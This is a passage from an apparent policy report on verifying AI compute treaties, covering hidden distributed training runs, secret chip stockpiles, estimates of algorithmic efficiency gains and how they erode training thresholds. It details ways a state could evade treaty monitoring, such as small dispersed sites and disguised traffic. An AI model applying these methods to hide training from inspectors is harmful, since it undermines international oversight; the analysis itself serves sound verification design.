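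At current rates this is about four and a half months. Under a treaty that greatly slowed all three, it would be about two years. A successful treaty would therefore make small, slow, secret runs more attractive, but it would also give monitors more time to find them.

Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem. Baker (2023) reports in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that a safeguards system focused on declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq is the best-known case. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly checked the declared reactor fuel at the Tuwaitha research centre while Iraqi scientists worked on uranium enrichment in other buildings on the site. Iraq also built an enrichment plant at Tarmiya and hid its power supply by burying the cable from a substation several kilometres away. The programme had been running for most of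 a decade when inspectors uncovered it in 1991, after the Gulf War.

Governments then strengthened the system with agreements called Additional Protocols, which make it much easier for inspectors to investigate suspicious undeclared sites, often after a tip from an intelligence agency. Baker finds no known major failures of this stronger version, though a plant that remained secret would not appear in that record.

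The stronger nuclear system is a better model for AI than the short-notice inspections under New START, which Rahman cites as a precedent. The United States and Russia could each carry out up to 18 of these inspections a year, but only at sites on an agreed list. Nuclear inspectors can swab a site for particles of enriched uranium years after the material was there, but AI inspectors would have no similar tool, because a hall that once held AI chips looks much like any other empty hall.

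### Training spread over many small sites

A state could avoid building one large site by splitting a training run between many small ones. With a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps before the sites average their changes. Chips in one building combine corrections after every step, so sites that average every 50 steps communicate a fiftieth as often. They can also compress the changes by a factor of about 150 with little loss. A connection of 100 megabits per second may then be enough, compared with 400 gigabits or more inside a modern data centre.

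As of May 2026, the largest published run of this kind had produced Covenant-72B, which has 72.7 billion weights. Training it took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about an eightieth of what Llama 3.1 needed and a two-hundredth of 10²⁶. The chips spent 94.5 percent of the time computing, so the slow connections hardly delayed them. The model performed about as well as the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023.

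Rahman used a simulator to estimate what larger runs would require if each site had at most the computing power of 16 H100s and a 100-megabit-per-second internet connection, and the runs could take about two years.

| Size of run | Sites | Chips | Hardware cost | Single-site run that would give an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | 32 H100s | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
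| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | 544 GH200s | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Llama 3.1) | 625 | 31,250 A100s | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | 75,296 H100s | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Much of the loss occurs because the copies become less alike as they train on different data, and an average of many copies can perform worse than the individual copies. Small sites also lack the memory for a very large model, so the state has to either train a smaller one for longer than is efficient or split the large one between sites and send far more data.

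Scattering a run removes the need for one large building but requires more chips. The increase is small for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP and about threefold for 10²⁵ FLOP. For 10²⁶ FLOP, Rahman's scheme uses about 75,000 H100s, whereas a single site running for the same two years at the same numerical precision would need about 2,000.

The largest figures are uncertain. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments that used at most 16 copies of models with up to 16 billion weights. New methods could reduce the losses. The simulator also assumes that the state has tens of trillions of words of training data for the largest runs, and that no site delays the others.

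If satellites miss anything below 10 megawatts, a state would probably not need thousands of sites, because it could use much bigger ones. In one of Rahman's examples, a run spread across seven sites loses about 40 percent of the work. At that rate, 13 sites with 1,000 H100s each could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Each site would draw about 1.4 megawatts and have the same sort of cooling equipment as a hospital. These 13 sites seem a more serious threat to a treaty than 4,706 tiny ones, because they need far fewer chips and people.

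Monitoring internet traffic would probably not expose the sites. Most traffic is encrypted, and a small site taking part in a 10²⁵ FLOP training run can need less than 40 megabits per second, which an ordinary broadband connection can easily supply. Operators can also disguise the traffic by varying its flow.

Chip registers and whistleblowers are more promising, since a scattered run needs extra chips and more people to install and repair them. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against companies but weak against states, which can keep insiders out of reach, and gives a chip register with location checks a middling rating against states. Inspectors who found one site might find evidence there of the others, but some newer training methods keep working when a few sites drop out, so inspectors would need to visit several suspected sites at the same time.

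The definition of a small site matters too. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips have slightly less computing power than 16 H100s but about three times as much memory, so they can hold a much larger model. Rahman recommends that states register any group of chips that exceeds 16 H100s in either computing power or memory. This would raise the cost of a secret run of 10²⁵ FLOP by about half.

### Chips set aside before an agreement

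A state could also buy chips before the agreement begins and keep them in a warehouse. They would use no power, need no cooling and send no response to location checks. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors can keep track of all new chips, inspectors only need to find the hidden ones once, when the agreement starts.

The parties could estimate the size of a stockpile by subtraction:

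missing chips = chips produced − chips declared − chips known to be destroyed.

A small error in the worldwide count of AI chips could hide a useful stockpile. The 8,000 H100s needed for a year-long run of 10²⁶ FLOP are 0.04 percent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. To rule out a stockpile of that size, worldwide records would have to be accurate to about one chip in 2,500, or one in 250,000 to rule out a stockpile of 80 chips.

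Records for a single country would involve smaller totals, but uncertainty about smuggling makes the records for China less reliable. Smuggled chips would suit a secret stockpile because smugglers have already disguised where the chips went.

The state could store a large stockpile of chips more easily than it could use them. Running a million H100s would take about 1.4 gigawatts, the output of a large power station. If the state kept every site below 10 megawatts, it would need at least 140 sites, with builders and technicians for each. A few thousand chips would fit in one such site. The state could also combine old chips with newer ones, since some methods of training across scattered sites work with a mixture.

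A government that expects a treaty can start diverting chips during negotiations, so it would help to start counting chips before governments agree on limits. Baker draws a similar lesson from nuclear arms control and recommends starting with an incomplete verification system whose gaps inspectors could quickly close later. Governments can also do some of this work alone. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to develop their own ways to monitor AI computing power, which would give the United States something to compare with China's first declaration.

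## How fast the computing power needed for a given result falls

The chip numbers for hidden sites assume today's training methods. A year-long run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 8,000 H100s, but developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. If they halve the amount needed, a cheating state needs only 4,000 chips. The faster the amount falls, the sooner chip counts stop being a good guide to what a state can build.

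The usual measure is the yearly algorithmic efficiency gain, g. If a certain capability takes R FLOP this year and R/g next year, the gain is g. If g stays the same, the FLOP needed after t years is

R / gᵗ.

Training Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024. If the computing power needed for a given result falls by a factor of 3 each year, a developer could match the model two years later with 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If it falls by a factor of 10 each year, the developer would need 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The requirement halves every 7.6 months in the first case and every 3.6 months in the second.

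The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading, because g covers every improvement in software, including better training data. It doesn't cover faster or cheaper chips, which lower the cost of an operation but not the number of operations. It also leaves out the computing power used to run the finished model. A developer can sometimes get the same test score from a smaller training run by having the model do more computation for each answer, and this still counts as a gain.

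### Catching up and moving ahead

Better methods let developers reproduce an existing capability with less compute (catch-up progress) or reach a new capability with the same compute (frontier progress). The catch-up rate determines how soon a state with a few hidden chips could match today's best model. The frontier rate determines how soon a state with a fixed number of chips could build something more dangerous than any existing model.

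Catch-up is easier to measure than frontier progress. An analyst finds the smallest training run that has reached a given test score and tracks how that minimum falls over time. For frontier progress, the compute that the old methods would have needed to match the newest model must be estimated, because nobody carries out that run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵. From the trend in its older models, it calculates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model. The gain is 10²⁶ divided by 3 × 10²⁵, or about 3.3.

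Catch-up will often be faster, because followers can copy the leader, while the leader has nobody to copy.

### Estimates from past models

The standard historical estimate is about 3 a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using their scores at predicting standard collections of text. They started from a formula for a model's prediction error:

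error = A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. They then multiplied N and D by factors that grow steadily with the date, so that a newer model behaves as if it were larger and had read more. The growth rates that best fitted the data imply that the compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months, which makes g about 2.7. The 95 percent range for the halving time, 4.5 to 14.3 months, corresponds to gains between 6.3 and 1.8. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range of 2 to 6.

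This estimate describes a past period and covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It omits the later stages that produced reasoning models. Ho and colleagues also assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth might be as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho, one of the paper's lead authors, called Whitfill's argument potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" in a 2026 article for Epoch AI.

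A later method gives a faster rate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, placing all the models on one scale even if they had taken different tests. To separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods, they used the equation

capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b,

where k is how much capability rises with compute and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, in three generations of Llama. It averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so

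g = exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

The analysis's main weakness is its uncertain estimate of k. The first two generations of Llama imply gains of 5 and 4, Llama 3.1 implies 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. The central estimate rises to 9 if the analysis follows the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable ones.

Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, so their figure is a reasonable guide to frontier progress. They calculate that capability would have risen by about 0.3 units a year with training compute held fixed, compared with 0.55 when compute was growing. By that estimate, slightly more than half of recent progress came from software, assuming the software would have improved as quickly without the larger training runs.

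The best-known high estimate, which is for catch-up progress, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 and tracked the smallest training run that had reached each of several score levels on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. The median gain across the levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold. Scher forecast a gain of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 percent range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

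Each trend rests on only a few models, and estimates at individual score levels ranged from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold gains a year. One critic objected that the result depended on two models, Llama 3.1 and xAI's Grok 3. Their developers had reportedly used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so any later model would look efficient by comparison. Scher reran the analysis without either model. The weighted average fell to 44 times a year, but the median stayed at 16, and the critic accepted that the objection was wrong.

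Training for the tests, leaked questions and the extra compute that newer reasoning models use at inference probably also inflate the result. Even so, the same critic expected the compute needed for one recent score level to fall about thirteenfold in a year, and the two agreed that 3 was too low for catch-up.

### What the 2026 studies add

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) found that progress at the frontier differed greatly from progress below it. The paper covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, scored on a difficult general-knowledge test. Improvements shared by the whole field reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last parts of the period, or roughly 3.4 per year.

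The computing power used by the smallest run able to reach one low score fell much faster. From January 2023 to March 2025, it fell fiftyfold among major developers, from about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to 2.5 × 10²¹, or about 6-fold a year. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold, or about 60-fold a year.

Mertens and colleagues also found that one company can train two models that differ more than fortyfold in efficiency. The smallest runs to reach a score, which set these minimums, may therefore have produced unusually lucky or specialised models. Other developers couldn't easily reproduce such models, and they may be much weaker outside the test.

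At the frontier, by contrast, they attributed 80 to 90 percent of performance to compute, which had grown about 5,000-fold. Compute's share may have fallen since then. In the 2026 article for Epoch AI, Ho notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

Ho also found published estimates of yearly gains from 1.1-fold to 300-fold, including their margins of error. The article compares two OpenAI models trained with about the same compute, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. The newer model does much better on a knowledge test, which implies a 2- to 5-fold gain a year. Ho's best guess for all stages of training is 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. *The Closing Window* (2026) puts the published estimates at 3-fold to 60-fold.

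The disagreement also matters beyond treaties. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) modelled whether AI could keep accelerating its own improvement without more chips or human researchers, and found that it did in 49 percent of simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the answer, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

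Past rates may also be a poor guide to the present if AI is speeding up research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judges that the rate of progress at Anthropic is already more than twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Cotra's main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusually deep access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion very well.

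A faster pace would have a large effect on g. If software progress doubles its speed, a sixfold reduction in the computing power needed takes six months instead of a year, so the yearly gain rises from a factor of 6 to a factor of 36.

### Why large runs gain more

A gain that companies achieve in very large runs may not be available to someone with few chips. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the innovations behind an estimated 22,000-fold gain in pretraining efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without particular innovations and found that the ones they tested reduced the computing power needed by less than tenfold in total. They estimated from other research that the rest contributed less than another tenfold, so they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold in small runs.

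Most of the rest seems to come from two changes that help more as runs get larger. The first was the switch from LSTMs to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. LSTMs read text one token at a time, while a Transformer can process a whole passage at once during training. A Transformer needed about an eighth of the compute an LSTM did to reach a fairly easy level of prediction error, and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. The second change corrected the balance between a model's size and the amount of text it trains on, which made little difference in small runs.

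Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to training runs of about 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023. At that size, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain, and the two changes contributed 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only about twentyfold.

This is a long extrapolation, because their largest Transformer had 29 million weights and Llama 3.1 has 405 billion. They also considered no innovations after 2023 and ran no experiments on training data.

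Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of their figures to compare efficiency gains with and without growth in run size. Between 2017 and 2025, as developers used ever larger runs, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, or about 3.5-fold a year. If every run had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen 155-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to Transformers. A state starting today would already be using them, so its future gain at that size could be even lower.

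Scale may matter even more than this calculation implies. The calculation treats mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, as a constant twofold saving. Forethought cites two studies that found 7-fold and 20-fold savings, which grew with the size of the training run. Reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, since a model has to solve some problems before it can learn from its successes, but nobody has measured this effect cleanly.

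In a hypothetical example of what this means for catch-up, better methods bring a tenfold efficiency gain each year in runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, a fivefold gain in runs from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵, and a twofold gain in smaller runs.

| Years from now | FLOP needed if the gain shrinks with the run | FLOP needed if the gain stays at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
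| 3 | 4 × 10²³ | 10²³ |
| 4 | 2 × 10²³ | 10²² |

The two columns match in the first year but differ by a factor of 20 by the fourth. It is therefore risky to assume that a gain measured over one year in large runs will continue for several years as the runs get smaller.

Scale dependence is less reassuring about a state that already has many chips. Davidson argues that companies' estimates contain little bias because they probably compare their methods every few months, and their compute grows only modestly in that time. In the earlier example, the gain might be 2.5 instead of 3.3 if the company tests its 2026 methods at the 2025 scale of 10²⁵ FLOP.

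Small developers still benefit from some improvements. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) found that combining methods that work at any scale made small models up to 3.5 times as efficient. They concluded that chip restrictions could slow progress without stopping it.

### How much comes from better data

Better data may explain much of why the smallest training run needed for a given test score shrank so fast, even if new methods do relatively little for small runs. Beren Millidge made this case in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and Ho largely accepts it in the article for Epoch AI. Developers used to train on raw text from the web. They now filter that text heavily, pay experts to write more, and generate some with other models, all to improve their own models at chosen tasks.

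Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, but the two designs don't look different enough to explain that. Ho is not sure that changes in training data explain the rest either, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and AI-written data still found very fast gains.

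Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea directly. They took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models with different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Newer text reduced the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both together reduced it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the whole period, which is less than the product of the two separate factors.

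They warn that careful filtering probably helps small models more than large ones, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Better training recipes also make very large runs possible, a benefit that small experiments can't detect.

A rough comparison in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* is consistent with this. In 2026, training a model called nanochat to match GPT-2 cost about $73, roughly 1/600 of what GPT-2 had cost seven years earlier. The author, who reports having no experience of training language models, guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better data 8, better learning methods 5 and other engineering 2.5. By these guesses, the factors other than hardware multiply to a 100-fold gain, or about 1.9-fold a year.

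Patel and Han used public text, most of it from the web, and did not test data written by stronger models. Such data can reduce the compute needed by much more in one step. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's capability and took 3 percent of the compute used to train the teacher. But a developer who had to train both models would use 103 percent of the compute needed for the teacher alone. Some of what looks like rapid catch-up therefore depends on compute that somebody else has already used.

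A state cut off from the leading models could no longer get new answers from them, but it could still use published methods, public text, and any open-weight or stolen models it already had. By training new models on those models' answers, it could still reproduce their abilities with little compute. Matching newer models would be harder. To surpass those older models, the state could train its own model on that model's best answers, found by letting it think for longer or by checking many attempts. Leading companies do this too, but it takes inference compute, which the state would also have to hide.

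### The range the evidence supports

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Recipes and public text in runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.6 |
| Forethought | Pretraining methods in runs of 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.9 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining from 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Mertens and colleagues | Improvements shared across the field | about 3.4 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Most capable models, without distilled ones | 6 (1 to 50) |
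| Epoch AI | Best guess for all stages of training | 10 (2 to 50) |
| Mertens and colleagues | Smallest run to reach a low score | about 6 or 60 |
| MIRI | Smallest run to reach various scores | 16 to 60 |

The evidence best supports an estimate that, for frontier progress, the computing power needed for a given result falls by a factor of 3 to 10 each year. The statistical margins of error are much wider than this range, and the current rate could be above it if AI has accelerated research as much as Cotra believes.

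The computing power that developers need to catch up could plausibly fall by a factor of 6 to 60 a year if they can learn from stronger models. A factor of 10 to 20 seems most likely, since Ho's best guess, Scher's forecast and the critic's are all in that range. The highest estimates depend most on unusual models and on training aimed at the tests.

Nobody has directly measured the rate for a state with few chips and no access to stronger models. Experiments with small training runs suggest that the computing power needed falls by a factor of about 2 a year, but they leave out the later stages of training, where much recent progress has occurred. A factor of 2 to 5 a year is a reasonable guess for such a state. If it can learn from a good open-weight model, the higher catch-up range applies until it has matched that model.

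## How far falling requirements erode a limit on computing power

A range for g makes it possible to estimate how long a limit on computing power would last. Suppose a dangerous capability takes R FLOP to train today, and an agreement forbids training runs above C FLOP. The limit prevents the capability only while R is greater than C. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, it reaches C after

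t = ln(R/C) / ln(g)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Yearly gain g | Years until R = C, starting from R = 10C | Starting from R = 100C | Starting from R = 1,000C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

Which row applies depends on whether anyone has already built a model with the capability. If nobody has, developers have nothing to copy, and the frontier rate of 3 to 10 times a year is the better guide. A hundredfold margin then lasts two to four years. If such a model exists and others can train on its answers, the rate is more likely 10 to 20 times a year, and the same margin lasts one and a half to two years.

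At g = 6, cutting C to a tenth makes the limit last only 1.3 years longer, and it outlaws many more useful training runs. Negotiators would also have to guess R, because nobody can measure how much computing power it will take to train a model that doesn't exist yet. If they overestimate R tenfold, the limit fails 1.3 years earlier than they expect.

### Legal runs and hidden runs

The formula gives the date when a developer could build the dangerous model without breaking any rule. A state that cheats may be able to build it sooner. If H is the largest training run the state could hide, the forbidden run becomes small enough to hide after ln(R/H) / ln(g) years.

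If a capability needs 10²⁷ FLOP today and that requirement falls by a factor of 6 each year, a state that obeys a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to wait 3.9 years to build it. With current chips, a patient state could probably hide a run of about 10²⁶ FLOP from satellites, so it could build the model in secret after 1.3 years. Tightening the limit to 10²³ FLOP would not delay the secret run, but if inspectors could reliably find anything above 10²⁵ FLOP, the cheating state would have to wait 2.6 years. Once a limit is below what a state can hide, it makes more sense to work on finding chips than on lowering the limit further.

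Better chips also raise H. If H grew by 30 percent a year, roughly the rate at which computing power per dollar improves, the cheat in the example would wait 1.1 years instead of 1.3.

*What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a post by Heim and Pilz for the research organisation GovAI, distinguishes two effects of falling requirements. These resemble catch-up and frontier progress, but they also include gains from cheaper hardware. The "access effect" is that more people can afford a given level of performance. For example, training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" is that a developer who spends as much as before gets a better model.

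Because of the performance effect, falling requirements don't necessarily erode the leaders' advantage. The companies with the most compute will usually reach a dangerous capability before others do. Heim and Pilz call this gap a critical period, when governments can prepare and the leaders can use their stronger models to build defences. For instance, the leaders could find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

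A fixed limit on training runs would shorten that warning. If no run may exceed C, a company with a million chips can't train a larger model than a company that can only just afford a run of size C. When better methods bring a dangerous capability down to C, both can build it at about the same time. If C were 10²⁴ FLOP, so could anyone able to run 80 H100s for a year. Heim and Pilz assume for simplicity that everyone benefits equally from new methods, but the large company would keep some advantage if it had better methods that it didn't share. It could also run more experiments.

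Some dangerous models fall outside any such limit from the start. Heim and Pilz mention specialised models that predict how viral proteins interact with their hosts, and these models may need little compute.

### Whether an agreement would slow the gains

The table assumes that g stays constant, but it may change even without an agreement. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Larger training runs also reduce loss, so these figures don't measure g directly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher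 Toby Ord worries the sudden acceleration is an artefact of the measurement. Still, the acceleration is a reason not to rely on the slowest rows of the table.

An agreement could push the other way, because researchers need compute to test new methods. Two studies of this effect reach very different conclusions.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining improvements that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett added up the compute used for the experiments in each improvement's original paper, then counted how many of the improvements would have been possible under various limits. About half would have been possible with the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, which eight H100s could supply in about a week. About half would also have been possible for researchers who owned no more than eight H100s.

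All the experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 could repeat in 28 hours. A quarter of the improvements used almost no compute in total, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and researchers could check them without training a full model. Some of these still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, which divides a model's memory among chips, was tested on hardware equal to about 50 H100s, so a limit on the number of chips would have blocked it but a limit on FLOP would not.

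Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But the study covers only published successes, so it omits failed experiments and everything the companies kept secret. It also omits later tests at larger scale and all training after pretraining. In addition, half of the improvements may account for much more or less than half of the progress.

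Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which compute is the only thing that limits research. In the long run,

growth rate of algorithms = (λ/β) × growth rate of experimental compute,

where λ is how strongly extra compute speeds up research and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have recently improved about 3.5-fold a year. If growth in experimental compute halved, the yearly gain would fall to the square root of 3.5, about 1.9, and a hundredfold margin would last more than seven years instead of less than four.

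A complete freeze on experimental compute would have a much larger effect. With β = 1, a value chosen only for illustration, algorithms would improve sixfold in four years instead of 150-fold.

As a partial check on their theory, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The length of task a model could complete rose with training compute roughly as the theory predicts. They don't consider the result decisive, and it doesn't test the more doubtful link between compute and new ideas.

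The two studies agree that research is using more compute. Barnett found that the total compute used for a typical innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, and that if the trend continued the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. The studies conflict over what would happen if researchers couldn't get that much compute. Barnett asks whether researchers could have tested a given idea under a limit, but not how long they would have needed to find it among the ideas that failed. Suppose 100 ideas fail for every one that works. A laboratory with eight H100s could run 100 experiments in about two weeks if each used as little compute as those in the Transformer paper, but would need a century if each used 10²³ FLOP.

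How far falling requirements erode the limit therefore depends on how many ideas remain that can be found with little compute. Barnett points out that researchers short of compute would look harder for such ideas. They might find methods especially suited to small runs, which would be the worst outcome for a treaty. But many past improvements helped only a little in small runs. An agreement that restricted experiments would probably reduce g without bringing it close to 1.

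AI researchers complicate this further. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If a treaty cut research compute by 90 percent and labour stayed the same, progress would continue at about 35 percent of its former speed. A sixfold annual efficiency gain would fall to 1.9-fold, and the hundredfold margin would last 7.2 years instead of 2.6. To cancel the effect, a laboratory would need 6.6 times as much labour. AI agents could supply the extra labour, and a few dozen chips can run hundreds of them.

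A formula based on companies with plenty of compute may not hold after such a deep cut. But Tadepalli's main finding is encouraging for limits on research compute. METR attributed 80 percent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, and Tadepalli argues that AI's share falls below half once growth in research compute is counted.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of training compute had typically been too high. Yet Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

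Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could miss some capable models, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported. Since June, the company has recommended 10²⁵ for rules on large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

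David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, had objected a few days earlier that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would impose costs on smaller developers and help their richer competitors. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP. If Anthropic's figures are typical, that estimate is too high for many leading models, though the largest may come closer to it.

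*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. The worry is reasonable, since a year-long run of 10²⁶ FLOP might be too small for satellites to detect. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic had said "most" models, so the strongest ones may have used more. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that a developer using this year's better methods would still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it.

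A cheating state would also need those methods. It could steal them, but to develop them itself it would have to run the experiments that produced them, and the computing power used for these doesn't count towards the final training run. This is why the disclosure weakens a threshold for single runs much more than a limit on all of a state's chips. The owner of a million H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, enough for 1,300 separate runs of 10²⁵. Under a threshold of 10²⁵ per run, it could use all of that for experiments, which would steadily increase what a run of 10²⁵ could achieve. A limit on total chips or research compute restricts the experiments too, so it slows the development of methods that would weaken it.

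### Lowering the threshold each year

The simplest repair is to reduce the threshold as methods improve:

C after t years = C today / gᵗ.

If the parties estimate g correctly and lower the threshold to match, the margin between the threshold and the dangerous capability never shrinks. An inexact estimate still helps. If they lower the threshold threefold a year while requirements fall sixfold, the margin halves each year, and a hundredfold margin lasts 6.6 years instead of the 2.6 it would last with a fixed threshold.

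Falling requirements make inspection harder, because inspectors have to look for smaller and smaller runs. The example below shows how a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP changes at g = 6.

| Years from now | Threshold | H100s that could reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 800 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 130 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²³ | 22 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²² | 4 |

By the third year the agreement would have to cover hardware as small as half an ordinary AI server. Satellites would have been useless from the start, and a register of groups of 16 or more chips would no longer be enough. As the threshold fell, it would also block more harmless work at universities and small companies. A falling threshold therefore suits a treaty that lasts a few years, or one that also slows research.

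### Limiting chips and research

Limits on total chips are easier to check in one respect, because small counting errors matter less. An error of 1 percent in the worldwide count leaves about 200,000 chips unaccounted for. That is far too many if the aim is to prevent any secret run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but it would matter much less if the limit allowed each side several million chips. However, a state could put its whole allowance into one training run, so the agreement would still need a rule on how states use their chips. A tight limit would also restrict hospitals and businesses that only want to run existing models.

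A limit on research compute avoids that problem by leaving the chips in place and restricting what companies do with them. Companies have started to publish some of the figures such a limit would require. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, for example, includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute. Someone would still have to decide which work counts as research.

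Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the safest definition would cover everything an AI company does, but they propose a narrower one so that companies can still work on safety and serve customers. In doubtful cases they would rather restrict harmless work than allow work that speeds up AI, and they treat activities that use little compute as negligible.

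Barnett's results show a risk in that last choice. The Transformer experiments would count as negligible today, as would those behind several other improvements on the list. The definition may work well for slowing large companies, whose progress depends on thousands of experiments, but badly for catching a small group with one very good idea. Under an agreement between governments, inspectors would also need access to a rival's research code.

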